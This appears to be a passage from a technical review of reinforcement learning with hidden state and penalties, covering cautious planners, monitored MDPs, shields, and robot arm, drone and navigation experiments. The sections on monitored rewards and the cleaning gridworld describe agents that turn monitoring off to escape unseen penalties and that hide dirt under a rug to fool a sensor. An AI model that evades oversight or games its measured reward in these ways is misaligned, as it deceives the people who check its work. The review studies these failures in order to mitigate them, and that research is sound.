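The method penalises unfamiliar terrain whether or not it is dangerous. Its inventors acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer about the gold.

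### Cautious routes while the reward is uncertain

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined the cautious planner with such questions. The agent moves through 12-by-12 grids. In each question, it proposes several possible reward functions, and a person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a given grid. The agent asks the same question about every grid in a batch and updates its beliefs after each answer. In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the person.

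Liampas compared two cautious rules for assigning a reward to each cell. One takes the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards, and the other takes the average minus 1 or 100 times the variance. A cell with one unfamiliar feature, whose weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, shows how much these rules differ.

| Planning rule | Reward for the unfamiliar cell |
|---|---|
| Average | 0 |
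| Average minus variance | −0.33 |
| Worst of 10 samples | −0.82 on average |
| Worst of 100 samples | −0.98 on average |
| Average minus 100 × variance | −33 |

The five rules use the same beliefs, but their implied penalties range from 0 to 33. Subtracting the variance once, the mildest of the four cautious rules, gave the best balance of reward and certainty in the experiments.

While the agent was still unsure of the reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less than the best policy. This gap closed abruptly once the agent had nearly identified the true reward. In one illustrated grid, the agent using the worst of 100 samples and the agent with a penalty of 100 times the variance both stayed near the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that an even larger variance penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action because its reward is certain.

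When the agent asked about batches of 10 grids, it identified the reward after one question, which required 10 answers. A version that asked about a single grid came close to the best policy after about 50 questions but never identified the reward completely. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. These figures come from a small study by one author, and a real person would find it harder to judge reward functions than the program did. Still, the detours ended when the agent received the missing information, which suggests that the lack of it had caused them.

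### Rewards the agent cannot always see

An agent may also know exactly where it is but not see the rewards for its actions. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model in which a monitor determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor, and it aims to maximise the sum of both rewards, including those it does not see.

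One set of experiments used a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 1 and penalty cells worth −10. In one version, the agent can ask to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2 from its return. In another, a button switches monitoring on and off, and the agent loses 0.2 for each step while it is on. The best policy goes around the penalty cells, never asking in the first version and turning monitoring off on the way in the second. Five versions of Q-learning, which differ in how they handle an unseen reward, were trained on these tasks. Each reached the same policy in all 100 training runs.

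| Treatment of an unseen reward | Grid where the agent can ask | Grid with a button |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells without asking, then asks at the goal | Presses the button, ignores penalty cells, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Asks at every step | Moves at random while monitoring is off |
| Estimate environment and monitor rewards separately, then add | Best policy | Pushes against a wall in one corner while monitoring is on |
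| Estimate them separately, put the environment first | Best policy | Never turns monitoring off |
| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | Best policy | Best policy |

If unseen rewards count as 0, a penalty disappears from the agent's total whenever the agent avoids feedback. A route across one penalty cell appears to earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 but really earns 0.8 − 10 = −9.2. In another example from Parisi and colleagues, moving from one place to another gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2. An agent that asks for feedback only on the way back can go back and forth forever, appearing to gain 2 per round trip while actually losing 8.

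A learner that doesn't update its estimates for moves without feedback ends up checking constantly, because it only learns how to act while someone is watching. Over a five-step walk, the checking fees then add up to as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

The agent that pushes against the wall has learned two correct estimates but combines them badly. Suppose the safe route takes six steps and a short route across penalty cells takes two. The environment estimate is higher for the safe route, while the monitor estimate is higher for the short route because reaching the goal sooner stops the fees. Each is computed as if the agent will later follow the route that is best for that estimate alone. With γ = 0.99, starting on the safe route scores 0.95 − 0.79 = 0.16, and pushing against the wall scores 0.94 − 0.59 = 0.35. The wasted step lowers each estimate only a little because it leaves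 both routes open. It also leaves the agent in the same position, so the agent pushes again.

The last learner in the table keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, so if it meets a penalty once while monitored, it also applies that penalty when it is not monitored. Parisi and colleagues prove that this learner reaches the best policy if it can keep returning to every situation, the monitor reveals each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never misreports. A learner that saw every reward still learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

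### Exploring when a look has a price

An agent must see a reward to learn it, and a common method of exploration can prevent it from doing so. An *optimistic* learner starts with a high estimate for everything it has not tried and lowers the estimate when the reward is smaller. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the source of the button example in the opening section, explains why this fails. Its example is a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty.

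When the optimistic agent collects the small coin without pressing the button, it observes no reward, so it does not lower its estimate. Both coins keep the same high estimate, and the agent always takes the nearer one. It never presses the button, because it already expects the highest possible reward and pressing it carries a known penalty. Adding visible penalties for distance from the large coin does not help, since collecting the small coin is still the quickest way to end them.

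Their alternative separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, and finds the lowest count, N. If log t / N is above a chosen threshold at step t, the agent goes to the state in that least-tried combination and takes the action. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent explores at step 10,000 if it has tried some combination 92 times or fewer. By step 1,000,000 this limit has risen only to 138, so exploring becomes rarer but never stops.

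To reach its target quickly, the agent uses a *successor representation*, an estimate of how much each action leads to each future state. Learning this estimate requires no rewards, so hidden rewards cannot distort it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy, and the agent outperformed existing methods in their small test environments.

The method applies to harmful actions too. With a threshold of 0.1, an agent in a grid with penalty cells would try each action that leads into one about 92 times by step 10,000, losing 10 each time. It would enter a cell more often if it could reach that cell from several sides. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a designer could not let a real robot learn about a staircase this way.

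### Guessing unseen rewards with a neural network

An agent that keeps a table of average rewards has no estimate for places where it never sees a reward, but a neural network can estimate these by generalising from similar places. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026) tests this with a robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. One network learns to predict rewards from the cases where the robot sees them, and another learns the policy from those predictions.

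If a supervisor watches only half of a room, a robot that stores its reward estimates in a table cannot learn the reward for watering plants in the other half, but one that estimates rewards with a neural network can, provided that the plants in both halves look alike. Agents with such a network came close to the best policy even in formally unsolvable tasks, meaning tasks where no policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can see.

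An agent can also generalise too far, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call *overgeneralisation*. For example, a robot that has only received rewards for watering ordinary plants may also water a cactus. Their remedy trains a group of reward networks and updates the policy using the k out of N sampled networks that give it the lowest expected reward. Suppose eight of ten networks predict a reward of 1 for watering the unfamiliar plant and two predict −1. An ordinary agent uses the average, 0.6, and waters the plant, while an agent that uses the two lowest predictions expects −1 and leaves it alone.

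This is close to the worst-case planner in Lavaland and has the same drawback. If the unfamiliar plant does need water, the cautious agent lets it dry out. Penalties for unfamiliar actions when learning from a fixed dataset trade off caution and reward in a similar way.

### Hiding dirt from a sensor

So far the penalty has depended on the true state, even when the agent could not see it. A designer may instead have only a sensor and penalise whatever it detects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cleaning robot that loses reward for every mess it sees, and so could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

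Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts every cell that does not look dirty, up to 24, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Tests of two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts confirmed that the sensor cannot distinguish hiding dirt from removing it.

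| Agent | Layouts | Sensor reading | Dirt delivered, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 20 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 20 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty and demonstrations | 1 | 23 | 2 |

The agent trained only on the sensor reading covered two cells and delivered nothing. Covering a cell and picking up dirt each raise the reading by 1 immediately, but an agent that picks up dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up more. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each cell the agent covered, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended at step 40. The agent trained with these penalties covered no cells and delivered two pieces of dirt.

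A penalty of 2 is large enough to deter covering, since each cover now earns 1 − 2 = −1. It is too small to deter the robot from picking up dirt and never delivering it, because the robot gets 1 at once and the penalty comes only at the end of the run. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later is worth only 0.98, so a robot with at least 14 steps left still gains by picking up a piece of dirt and keeping it. For the same reason, the threshold in *Safe Value Functions* grows when failure takes longer to arrive.

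The second penalty is also a hidden-state penalty, because it depends on the time. The network receives the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time, so the agent cannot tell whether it has 30 steps left to reach the bin or 3.

The published totals suggest that this mattered. Osei proves that, in this grid, the rise in the sensor reading equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised events. For the final agent, the reading rose by 3, with 2 pieces of dirt delivered and 1 penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, that event must be a piece of dirt it was still carrying at the end, although the paper describes the policy as free of this behaviour. Osei attributes the unfinished work to back-and-forth movement near the edges of the grid. The sensor-only agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since two covers should raise the reading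 from 20 to 22, but the paper reports 23.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the sensor-only agent. This suggests that the penalty alone may not teach a robot to deliver dirt. The results also come from only one trained agent of each kind, on one fixed layout.

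Even if the penalty worked completely, it would depend on information that the sensor lacks. The training program could subtract 2 for each covered cell because the simulator recorded the covering. A designer could not apply that penalty in a house where nobody can detect a rug over the dirt.

### Remembered harm and a two-cell loop

A penalty can also keep affecting an agent after the event that caused it. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a single-author preprint, describes 14 ways a robot that plans its route on a grid can waste effort, including rewriting the route repeatedly, pausing when options are nearly tied and refusing to enter unmapped space. Howard calls these neuroses, but each has an ordinary cause in the planner.

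The simplest case is a loop between two cells. Each cell has a "fear" value, and at every step the agent moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest value. Cell A has a value of 0.1 and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the agent moves from A to the cell with 0.3, called B. The neighbours of B are A and two cells with values of 0.4, so the agent moves back to A and repeats these two moves forever.

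This agent can observe everything, and its values never change. It loops because its rule considers only one step ahead, has no memory and contains no goal. If the agent could stay where it was, it would stop in A. Howard says that a small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop, but in this example the penalty has to be more than 0.3, or A still looks better than the cells with 0.4. Forbidding an immediate return also breaks the loop, and it doesn't require choosing a number.

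Howard also ran an agent on a 10-by-10 map with several food cells, some of them poisonous. The agent sees all the food but cannot tell which is poisonous. When it eats poisonous food, it stores a memory that raises the penalty on nearby cells. In one logged decision, the agent walked 12 steps to reach food that was 10 steps away, and in another it walked 5 steps to one food cell when another was 4 steps away. Howard concludes that learned avoidance can cause detours even when the agent sees the whole map.

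The agent cannot see the poison, however. Avoiding places that resemble past hazards could then be sensible, but it makes less sense here because the program puts new food in a random place whenever the agent eats, so an old memory is poor evidence of where the next poison will be.

The logged costs support remembered harm as the reason for the detour in only one of the two examples. In the shorter example, the chosen path has 5 steps and a memory cost of 2.76, for a total of 7.76. Applying the same weight to the memories on the 4-step path gives a total of about 8.04, so the agent chose the path with the lower total. In the longer example, the chosen path has 12 steps and a memory cost of 8.15, for a total of 20.15, but the same calculation gives a lower total, about 19.4, for the 10-step path. Unless the planner weights some memories more than others, remembered harm does not explain that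 detour.

To keep the robot from wavering between plans, Howard proposes that it either commit to the next few steps before reconsidering or switch only if the new plan is better by a fixed margin. A serious risk or an important new observation would override either rule.

These rules can be tried on the fork from the section on best policies, where the robot may turn round after each noisy reading as its belief changes. Suppose the robot needs a margin of 2 to switch routes. An alarm makes the detour better by 19.8, so the robot switches to it. A later all-clear makes the direct route better again, but only by 1, so the robot stays on the detour. It would need another all-clear to turn back. With a margin of 20, the robot would not switch even after the alarm, and would walk on towards a hazard with a probability of 0.31.

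Howard reports no measurements of these remedies. The map with poisonous food was too simple to produce most of the 14 patterns, and Howard illustrates those with small constructed examples. The preprint is most useful as a list of things to test, and as evidence that a planner can waver or make a detour even without a hidden-state penalty.

### Blocking actions instead of penalising them

A designer can also use a *shield*, a program that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, much like the safety filters discussed earlier. When the agent cannot see the full state, the shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in. It allows an action only if the agent could take it in any of those states and still avoid the hazard afterwards.

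Suppose a corridor has a stairwell in square 4 and the robot knows only that it is in square 1 or square 3. Moving east is harmless from square 1, but from square 3 the robot would fall down the stairwell. The shield therefore blocks the move until an observation rules out square 3, however unlikely square 3 is. If the chance of being in square 3 is 1% and the penalty for falling is 100, the expected penalty for moving east is 1, and a robot without the shield may well move.

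In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) tested shielding with deep reinforcement learning in grid-based tasks where rewards are rare. To build the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A carefully integrated shield kept agents safe during training, and it could also speed up learning and improve their final performance. This is plausible because a shielded agent does not waste runs on disasters, and its value estimates do not have to account for large penalties.

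A shield can be far too cautious when sensors are noisy. In the tiger problem any clue may be wrong, so no number of clues rules out a tiger behind either door. A shield against meeting the tiger would block both doors and leave the agent listening forever, as an unlimited penalty would. Carr and colleagues suggest using the shield early in training and removing it later if it is too conservative. In their experiments, agents that first learned with a shield remained safe without it.

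## Experiments with simulated and physical robots

Because researchers can rarely compute the best policy for a robot that moves continuously, they train the same robot with and without one part of the reward, or with different weights on it. They compare how often the robot reaches its goal, how often it collides and how far it travels.

### An arm that cannot see the pillars

Hao's simulated arm has to move its hand to a random point in a small region behind two pillars. The straight line from the start to any goal crosses at least one pillar. The pillars have a radius of 30 mm in training and drift at random by up to 15 mm. The arm's network has no memory and does not observe the pillars, so it can learn about their size only from the reward.

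At each step, the arm receives a penalty equal to its distance to the goal in metres plus 0.05. It receives a further penalty of 0.2 if the step ends inside a pillar, and a reward of 5 for reaching the goal. The simulated pillars are not solid, so the hand can pass through one and still reach the goal.

The collision penalty is zero everywhere outside a pillar, whether the hand is 1 mm or 100 mm away. Longer paths lose more reward, so the best path grazes the surface. Hao therefore added a proximity cost. If d is the horizontal distance in millimetres from the hand to a pillar's surface, each pillar closer than 80 mm subtracts

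1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

at every step, as long as the hand is below the pillar's top. The cost is 1.5 at the surface (and inside the pillar), 0.375 at 40 mm and zero at 80 mm. It is not potential-based, because the arm never gets the cost back when it moves away, so it can change the best policy.

Hao trained 30 arms with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested each arm on 50 goals. The table shows how often the arms reached the goal without touching a pillar.

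| Pillar radius | With proximity cost | Without proximity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 22.8% |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

The difference could be due to chance at the training radius, but it is far too large for that at every larger radius. In training conditions, the hand's closest approach to a pillar averaged 47.9 mm with the proximity cost and 9.6 mm without it, so a 10 mm increase in radius is enough to eliminate the smaller margin.

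These margins may be slightly too large, because Hao measures the distance once per step and the hand moves about 5 cm in a step. If two successive positions are both 39.6 mm from a pillar's centre, the midpoint between them can be as close as 31 mm. With the proximity cost, the same calculation reduces 77.9 mm to 74 mm, so any overestimate mainly affects the arms with the small margin.

The margin is fixed because the arm cannot observe a pillar's radius. Its path depends only on the goal, so the hand stays about 77.9 mm from the centre of the nearest pillar whatever the radius. At a radius of 55 mm, this leaves an average clearance of 22.9 mm, and the arm collides in 5.3% of runs. Hao also tested a conventional planner that reads the position and radius of each pillar. It kept about 49 mm away at every radius and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long as the arm's.

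The proximity cost lengthened the arm's path from 0.48 m to 0.57 m. The pillars' surfaces are about 64 mm apart in training, so a hand midway between them has 32 mm of clearance. The average clearance of 47.9 mm suggests that most arms went around both pillars. Arms with the cost ran out of time in 5.7% of runs at the training radius. They reached 84% of the goals at the far edge of the region and 98% of the others, while arms without the cost reached 99% of both. Hao did not find the cause.

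### Why a larger collision penalty did not create a margin

Hao also trained arms without the proximity cost and raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 or 10. With a penalty of 5, one arm in ten succeeded safely in at least half of its runs at the largest radius, and with a penalty of 10, two in ten did. All 30 arms trained with the proximity cost did so. The penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the average clearance rose only to 17.3 mm.

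The averaging argument for hidden penalties suggests why. The best policy weighs the penalty by the probability of a collision. In training, the pillars drift by at most 15 mm, so beyond that distance the probability is zero and a larger penalty has no effect. The arm's random actions during training may extend the risky zone a little. The measured 17.3 mm is close to 15 mm, but the ten arms varied too much for the match to be strong evidence.

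A designer could extend the effect of the collision penalty by varying the pillars' radius in training. If every radius from 30 to 55 mm were equally likely, a point 50 mm from the centre would be inside the pillar in one run out of five, so a penalty of 10 would average 2 per step there. Hao did not vary the radius, because the aim was to test sizes the arm had never met. The proximity cost instead builds in the designer's judgement that a pillar might be thicker than the ones in training.

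In preliminary runs, Hao ended each run at the first collision. Arms without the proximity cost then collided in every training run, so Hao let runs continue after a collision. Hao does not explain why the arms collided, but the reward may be the cause. At 40 cm from the goal, the arm loses about 0.45 per step. It loses about 1.5 if it hits a pillar after three steps, but about 45 before discounting if it wanders for all 100 steps. An arm that has not yet found the goal therefore does better by crashing early, and even a collision penalty of 10 would not change that.

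However, because runs continue after a collision, colliding loses little reward. Some of the failures in the table may come from arms that went through a pillar because doing so lost less reward than going around it. Hao acknowledges that the collision rates measure safety under this reward, not physical safety.

Hiding the pillars also did not cause the main difference. Hao added the pillars' positions and clearances to the observations and retrained 20 arms with each reward. At the largest radius, arms without the proximity cost still collided in 83.1% of runs, compared with at most 1.2% for arms with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalising proximity creates a margin and that penalising contact alone does not. It is weaker evidence of how a hidden hazard changes behaviour, because the arms behaved similarly when they could see it.

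### A proximity cost can be too large

Hao trained ten arms at each of three weights on the proximity cost, with these results:

| Weight | Clearance in training conditions | Path length | Safe success at 30 mm | Safe success at 55 mm | Collisions at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.515 m | 91.0% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.581 m | 95.2% | 89.8% | 5.8% |
| 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 0.764 m | 55.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

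The smallest and largest weights give similar safe success at 55 mm. At 0.75 the arms hit the pillars, while at 3.0 they rarely hit anything but often fail to reach the goal. A designer who tracked only collisions would choose 3.0, although three of the ten arms with that weight almost never reached the goal, even with pillars of the training size.

### A drone that can point its camera

Unlike the arm, the drone of Malczyk and colleagues can reduce its penalty for unknown space by turning its camera. Unknown cubes 10 cm wide count towards the penalty if they are within 0.4 m of the drone, a region that holds about 270 cubes.

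If the drone flies 30 cm from a flat wall, about a dozen of these cubes lie beyond the wall's surface. If it moves sideways into space that its camera has never covered, about 130 cubes, or half the sphere, may be unknown. The penalty for flying into unseen space can therefore be about ten times the penalty for flying close to a wall.

Giving unknown and occupied cubes the same penalty treats every unknown cube as an obstacle. If only 5% of unknown cubes contained an obstacle, a penalty matching their average risk would be a twentieth of the penalty for an occupied cube. The excess would make a robot that cannot inspect unknown cubes avoid a lot of harmless space, but it matters less for a drone that can remove the penalty by moving its camera.

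Malczyk and colleagues trained drones in simulated corridors 10 to 12 metres long, with randomly placed obstacles and a limit of 10 seconds per run. Some drones had a fixed camera and others a movable one. Some drones also received a map of the surrounding 2.1 metres that marked each cube as free, occupied or unknown. A drone without this map had to remember which places its camera had covered, so the penalty depended partly on information missing from its current observation. The table gives results with 30 obstacles.

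| Camera | Local map | Reached goal | Ran out of time | Crashed | Share of space seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 65.3% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed | Yes | 85.5% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
| Movable | No | 83.2% | 0.5% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Movable | Yes | 95.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Movable, with a reward for seeing new space | Yes | 94.3% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 63.4% |

Adding the map to a fixed camera prevented most crashes, but the drones ran out of time more often. With 20 obstacles, the share of runs that timed out rose from 4.8% to 14.7%. One possible reason is that the map showed these drones which space was unseen, but they had to turn their whole body to look at it, though the paper does not describe what the drones did in those runs. With a movable camera and the map, few drones crashed or ran out of time.

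A separate reward for every newly seen cube, not the penalty, raised the share of space seen from 43.4% to 63.4%. Seeing more barely affected the success rate. In a simulated train station, where the goal was about 42.5 metres away, the same reward raised the share from about 47.5% to 61%.

The study does not measure the effect of the unknown-space penalty, because the penalty's weight never changes and no drone was trained with a penalty for occupied cubes alone. A direct test would keep the occupied-cube penalty constant and increase the unknown-cube penalty from zero, for both kinds of camera. If penalising unknown space makes robots hesitate when they cannot look into it, timeouts should rise with the penalty mainly for the fixed camera.

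Malczyk and colleagues also flew a real drone, using the policy with the extra reward for looking. It crossed a cluttered corridor 15 metres long and 3 metres wide, pointing its camera at unseen areas as it went. At a T-junction, it scanned the side branch with the camera before turning its body. A policy with a fixed camera, which could move only in directions the camera covered, got stuck in narrow parts of the same course. With two panels removed, that policy reached the goal but hit something on the way. The paper gives no success rates for these flights, so they show that the behaviour can transfer to hardware but not how reliably.

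### The freezing robot

Robots also froze long before designers trained them with such penalties. Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A robot in a crowd predicts where each pedestrian will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. When the crowd is dense enough, every path forward looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a safe path usually exists.

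Suppose the standard deviation of a pedestrian's predicted position grows by 0.3 metres for every second the robot predicts ahead. After five seconds it is 1.5 metres, and the band that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time is about 6 metres wide. A single pedestrian can then block a corridor 4 metres wide in the robot's plan. The robot stops because every way forward carries too much estimated risk, as it did for the robot at the fork with a penalty above 200.

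Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each pedestrian would not solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together. A better camera would not show where people will walk, because that depends partly on what the robot does next.

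### Turning back again and again

The drone's penalty treats unknown space as occupied. A planner that has to cross an unmapped building may instead treat unseen space as free, since otherwise it might find no route. The robot may then head towards a wall and have to turn back.

Kong and colleagues describe robots wavering between waypoints, which they call *navigation deadlock oscillation*, after the deadlocks that can halt computer programs. In one example, the robot does not know that the door to the next room is behind it, so the shortest route to the goal appears to go through a wall. Sensor noise can make the wavering worse when it causes blocked places to be marked as passable.

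New information alone could not keep the robot turning back forever, because a building holds a limited amount of it and a robot with a perfect memory of its map would eventually have nothing new to learn. If the cycle never ends, either noise must keep changing the map or the planner's scores must depend on where the robot stands. In Howard's two-cell loop, for example, nothing changes and the agent still goes back and forth.

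Kong and colleagues' planner represents its surroundings as a graph of points joined by unobstructed straight lines. For each point, the policy receives the position, the distance to the goal, the amount of unexplored boundary nearby and how many times the robot has visited. The researchers compared the full planner with a version that lacked the visit count. In a large simulated indoor environment, the version without the count travelled 1,036 metres, and a person had to guide it out of a trap five times. The full planner travelled 681 metres without help. In a simulated forest, the version without the count travelled 387 metres and the full planner 272, and neither needed help. In a small indoor environment the distances were almost the same, at 20.0 metres without the count and 19.7 with it, probably because a short trip gives a robot little chance to turn back.

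The planner was also tested on a wheeled robot in a real building with several rooms, with the first waypoint placed behind a nearby wall to create a trap. The robot travelled 109 metres without help. With a conventional planner it travelled 132 metres and needed help three times.

The visit count largely removed the wavering, which supports the view that a lack of memory caused it. Kong and colleagues describe one term in the training reward as a penalty for standing still, but the published formula subtracts the distance the robot moves, so it penalises movement unless its weight is negative. The comparison does not test this term, and the visit count may also have had to counteract some tendency to stay still.

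*Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the memory into a hand-written program. At each step the program picks random points near the robot and scores them as possible intermediate goals. It treats unseen space as free and the robot's last eight positions as obstacles, and gives higher scores to points that lead around whatever blocks the way to the target. It keeps the previous intermediate goal until the robot gets close to it or a new one scores better by a set margin, much like the commitment rules Howard proposed.

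A list of eight positions is long enough to discourage a quick reversal but too short to recognise a loop around a whole room. Gu and colleagues kept it this short because a longer list would block too much of the space around the robot. Kong and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving the policy a visit count, which doesn't forbid any place. This matters in a dead end, where the robot has to go back the way it came.

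### Penalties on distance and on revisiting places

A designer can also penalise wandering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Think before Go*, trained a simulated robot to find the place shown in a photograph inside an unfamiliar building. A large vision-language model suggests a short-term plan every 15 steps, such as walking to the end of the hallway, and a smaller network chooses the movements.

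Their basic reward increases with every metre the robot gets closer to the goal and decreases by the same amount when it moves away. It also subtracts 0.01 per step. Walking back and forth therefore reduces the reward very little, so they added two terms, each with a weight of 0.2. One subtracts the distance the robot moves, and the other subtracts 0.02 whenever the robot is in a 25 cm cell it has already visited. A forward step of 25 cm then has a penalty of 0.05, and a revisit adds another 0.004.

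These are hidden-state penalties because the simulator computes them from the robot's exact position, while the robot receives only camera images, the text plan and its own previous actions. It has to recognise from memory when it has returned to a place. The published formula also counts turning on the spot as a revisit, because the robot stays in a cell it has already visited. Turning is the only way this robot can look around without moving, so the term slightly penalises looking around.

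**The path-length term can change the best policy.** Li and colleagues write it as the change in a running total, which resembles potential-based shaping, but the total is not zero at the end of a run. Ignoring discounting, the terms sum to minus the path length, which depends on how the robot moved. Resetting the total to zero on the last step would preserve the best policy, but the term would then no longer discourage detours.

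In the main text, Li and colleagues describe the revisit term as a counter that only rises, and such a counter can also change the best policy. The appendix instead defines the term as 0.02 in a visited cell and zero in a new one, and the robot's reward falls or rises by the change in this value. Under a literal reading of this definition, the robot gets the penalty back when it enters a new cell, and ten steps through visited cells lower its reward no more than one does. Li and colleagues say that the penalty consistently lowers the reward, which fits the counter better.

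The weight can determine whether searching is worthwhile. A robot that starts 8 metres from the goal earns about 8 for closing the distance and up to 10 for finishing at the right place and angle. If the weight is 1, a search longer than about 18 metres loses more than it gains, even if it is certain to succeed. At a weight of 0.2, the limit is about 90 metres. (This ignores discounting and the smaller terms.)

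The table shows Li and colleagues' results for different weights. Their efficiency score is the average ratio of the shortest path length to the robot's path length, with failures counted as zero. The last column divides this score by the success rate to give the efficiency of the successful runs alone.

| Weight | Success rate | Efficiency score | Efficiency of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
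| 0 | 93.4% | 66.2% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 94.0% | 71.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 73.3% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 70.8% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 71.8% | 65.9% | 92% |

At a weight of 1, the robot follows an almost direct path when it succeeds but fails in more than a quarter of runs. It may have given up on goals that required a longer search, as the calculation suggests, or avoided the backtracking needed to correct a mistake. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation but tested neither. The efficiency score is highest at a weight of 0.5, where the success rate is already 4 points lower than with no penalty, so a designer who looked only at that score would miss the drop in success rate.

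When Li and colleagues tested the two terms separately, each raised the efficiency score but lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points. With both terms, the success rate was 94.0%, compared with 93.4% with neither. Differences this small may be noise. For their main comparison, they report a variance below 0.001 across three training runs, which is consistent with a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points.

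Li and colleagues warn that an untrained robot may learn to favour "doing nothing" if these penalties apply from the start, because standing still avoids most of the penalty. They therefore trained the robot with the basic reward until it made steady progress towards goals before adding the penalties. They report no run with the penalties on from the beginning, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also did not give the robot a visit count like Kong and colleagues', which might have reduced the wandering without penalising a robot that has to turn back.

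## Benchmark studies of instability during training

Researchers often compare learning algorithms by training each one on the same tasks and plotting its return, and sometimes its safety cost, during training. A curve that swings up and down shows that training is unstable, but the instability can have several causes. The agent may lack information that determines when a run ends or how much reward it earns. The training program may change the penalty coefficient while the agent is still learning to respond to it. Or the agent may learn from a fixed dataset and have no way to test doubtful predictions.

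### A time limit the agent cannot see

Most training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's observations often leave out how many remain. Pardo et al. (2018) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this omission alone can destabilise training. Two moments that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent but have different values, so the agent faces a POMDP even if it sees everything else.

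Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, each run stops after 1,000 steps, and there is no discounting. An upright pole is worth 1,000 at the start of the run and 1 on the last step. Many learners estimate values by *bootstrapping*, which means adding the estimated value v of the next state to the reward just received. On 999 steps out of 1,000, the learner moves its estimate towards 1 + v. On the last step there is no next state, so it moves the same estimate towards 1. These updates balance when v = 1 + 0.999v, which gives v = 1,000, so the robot values an upright pole at 1,000 even on the last step.

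Discounting reduces the conflict. With γ = 0.99, the true value stays close to 100 for the first half of the run and drops to 1 only at the end, so a single estimate is wrong for fewer steps.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, on 19 simulated control tasks. They compared versions with and without the remaining time as an extra input, using ten random seeds for each. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the version without the remaining time often kept pace at first and then levelled off. As a robot gets better at not falling over, more of its runs last until the time limit, so conflicting value targets become more common. At γ = 1, the version without the remaining time often diverged drastically. On a simulated hopping robot, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling. Unreliable value estimates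 can therefore lead a robot to stand still even when there is no penalty on movement.

A small grid shows the error in isolation. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching another gives 20. Each move gives −1, staying put gives 0, and a run lasts three steps. A Q-learning agent without a clock learns a value of 49 for the cell next to the larger goal. For cells further away, Pardo and colleagues derive a value of −1 plus two thirds of the discounted value of the best neighbour. With γ = 0.99, the cells two, three and four steps away have values of 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. An agent that starts four steps away cannot reach the goal within three steps, but it sets off anyway and receives −3, when staying put would have given 0.

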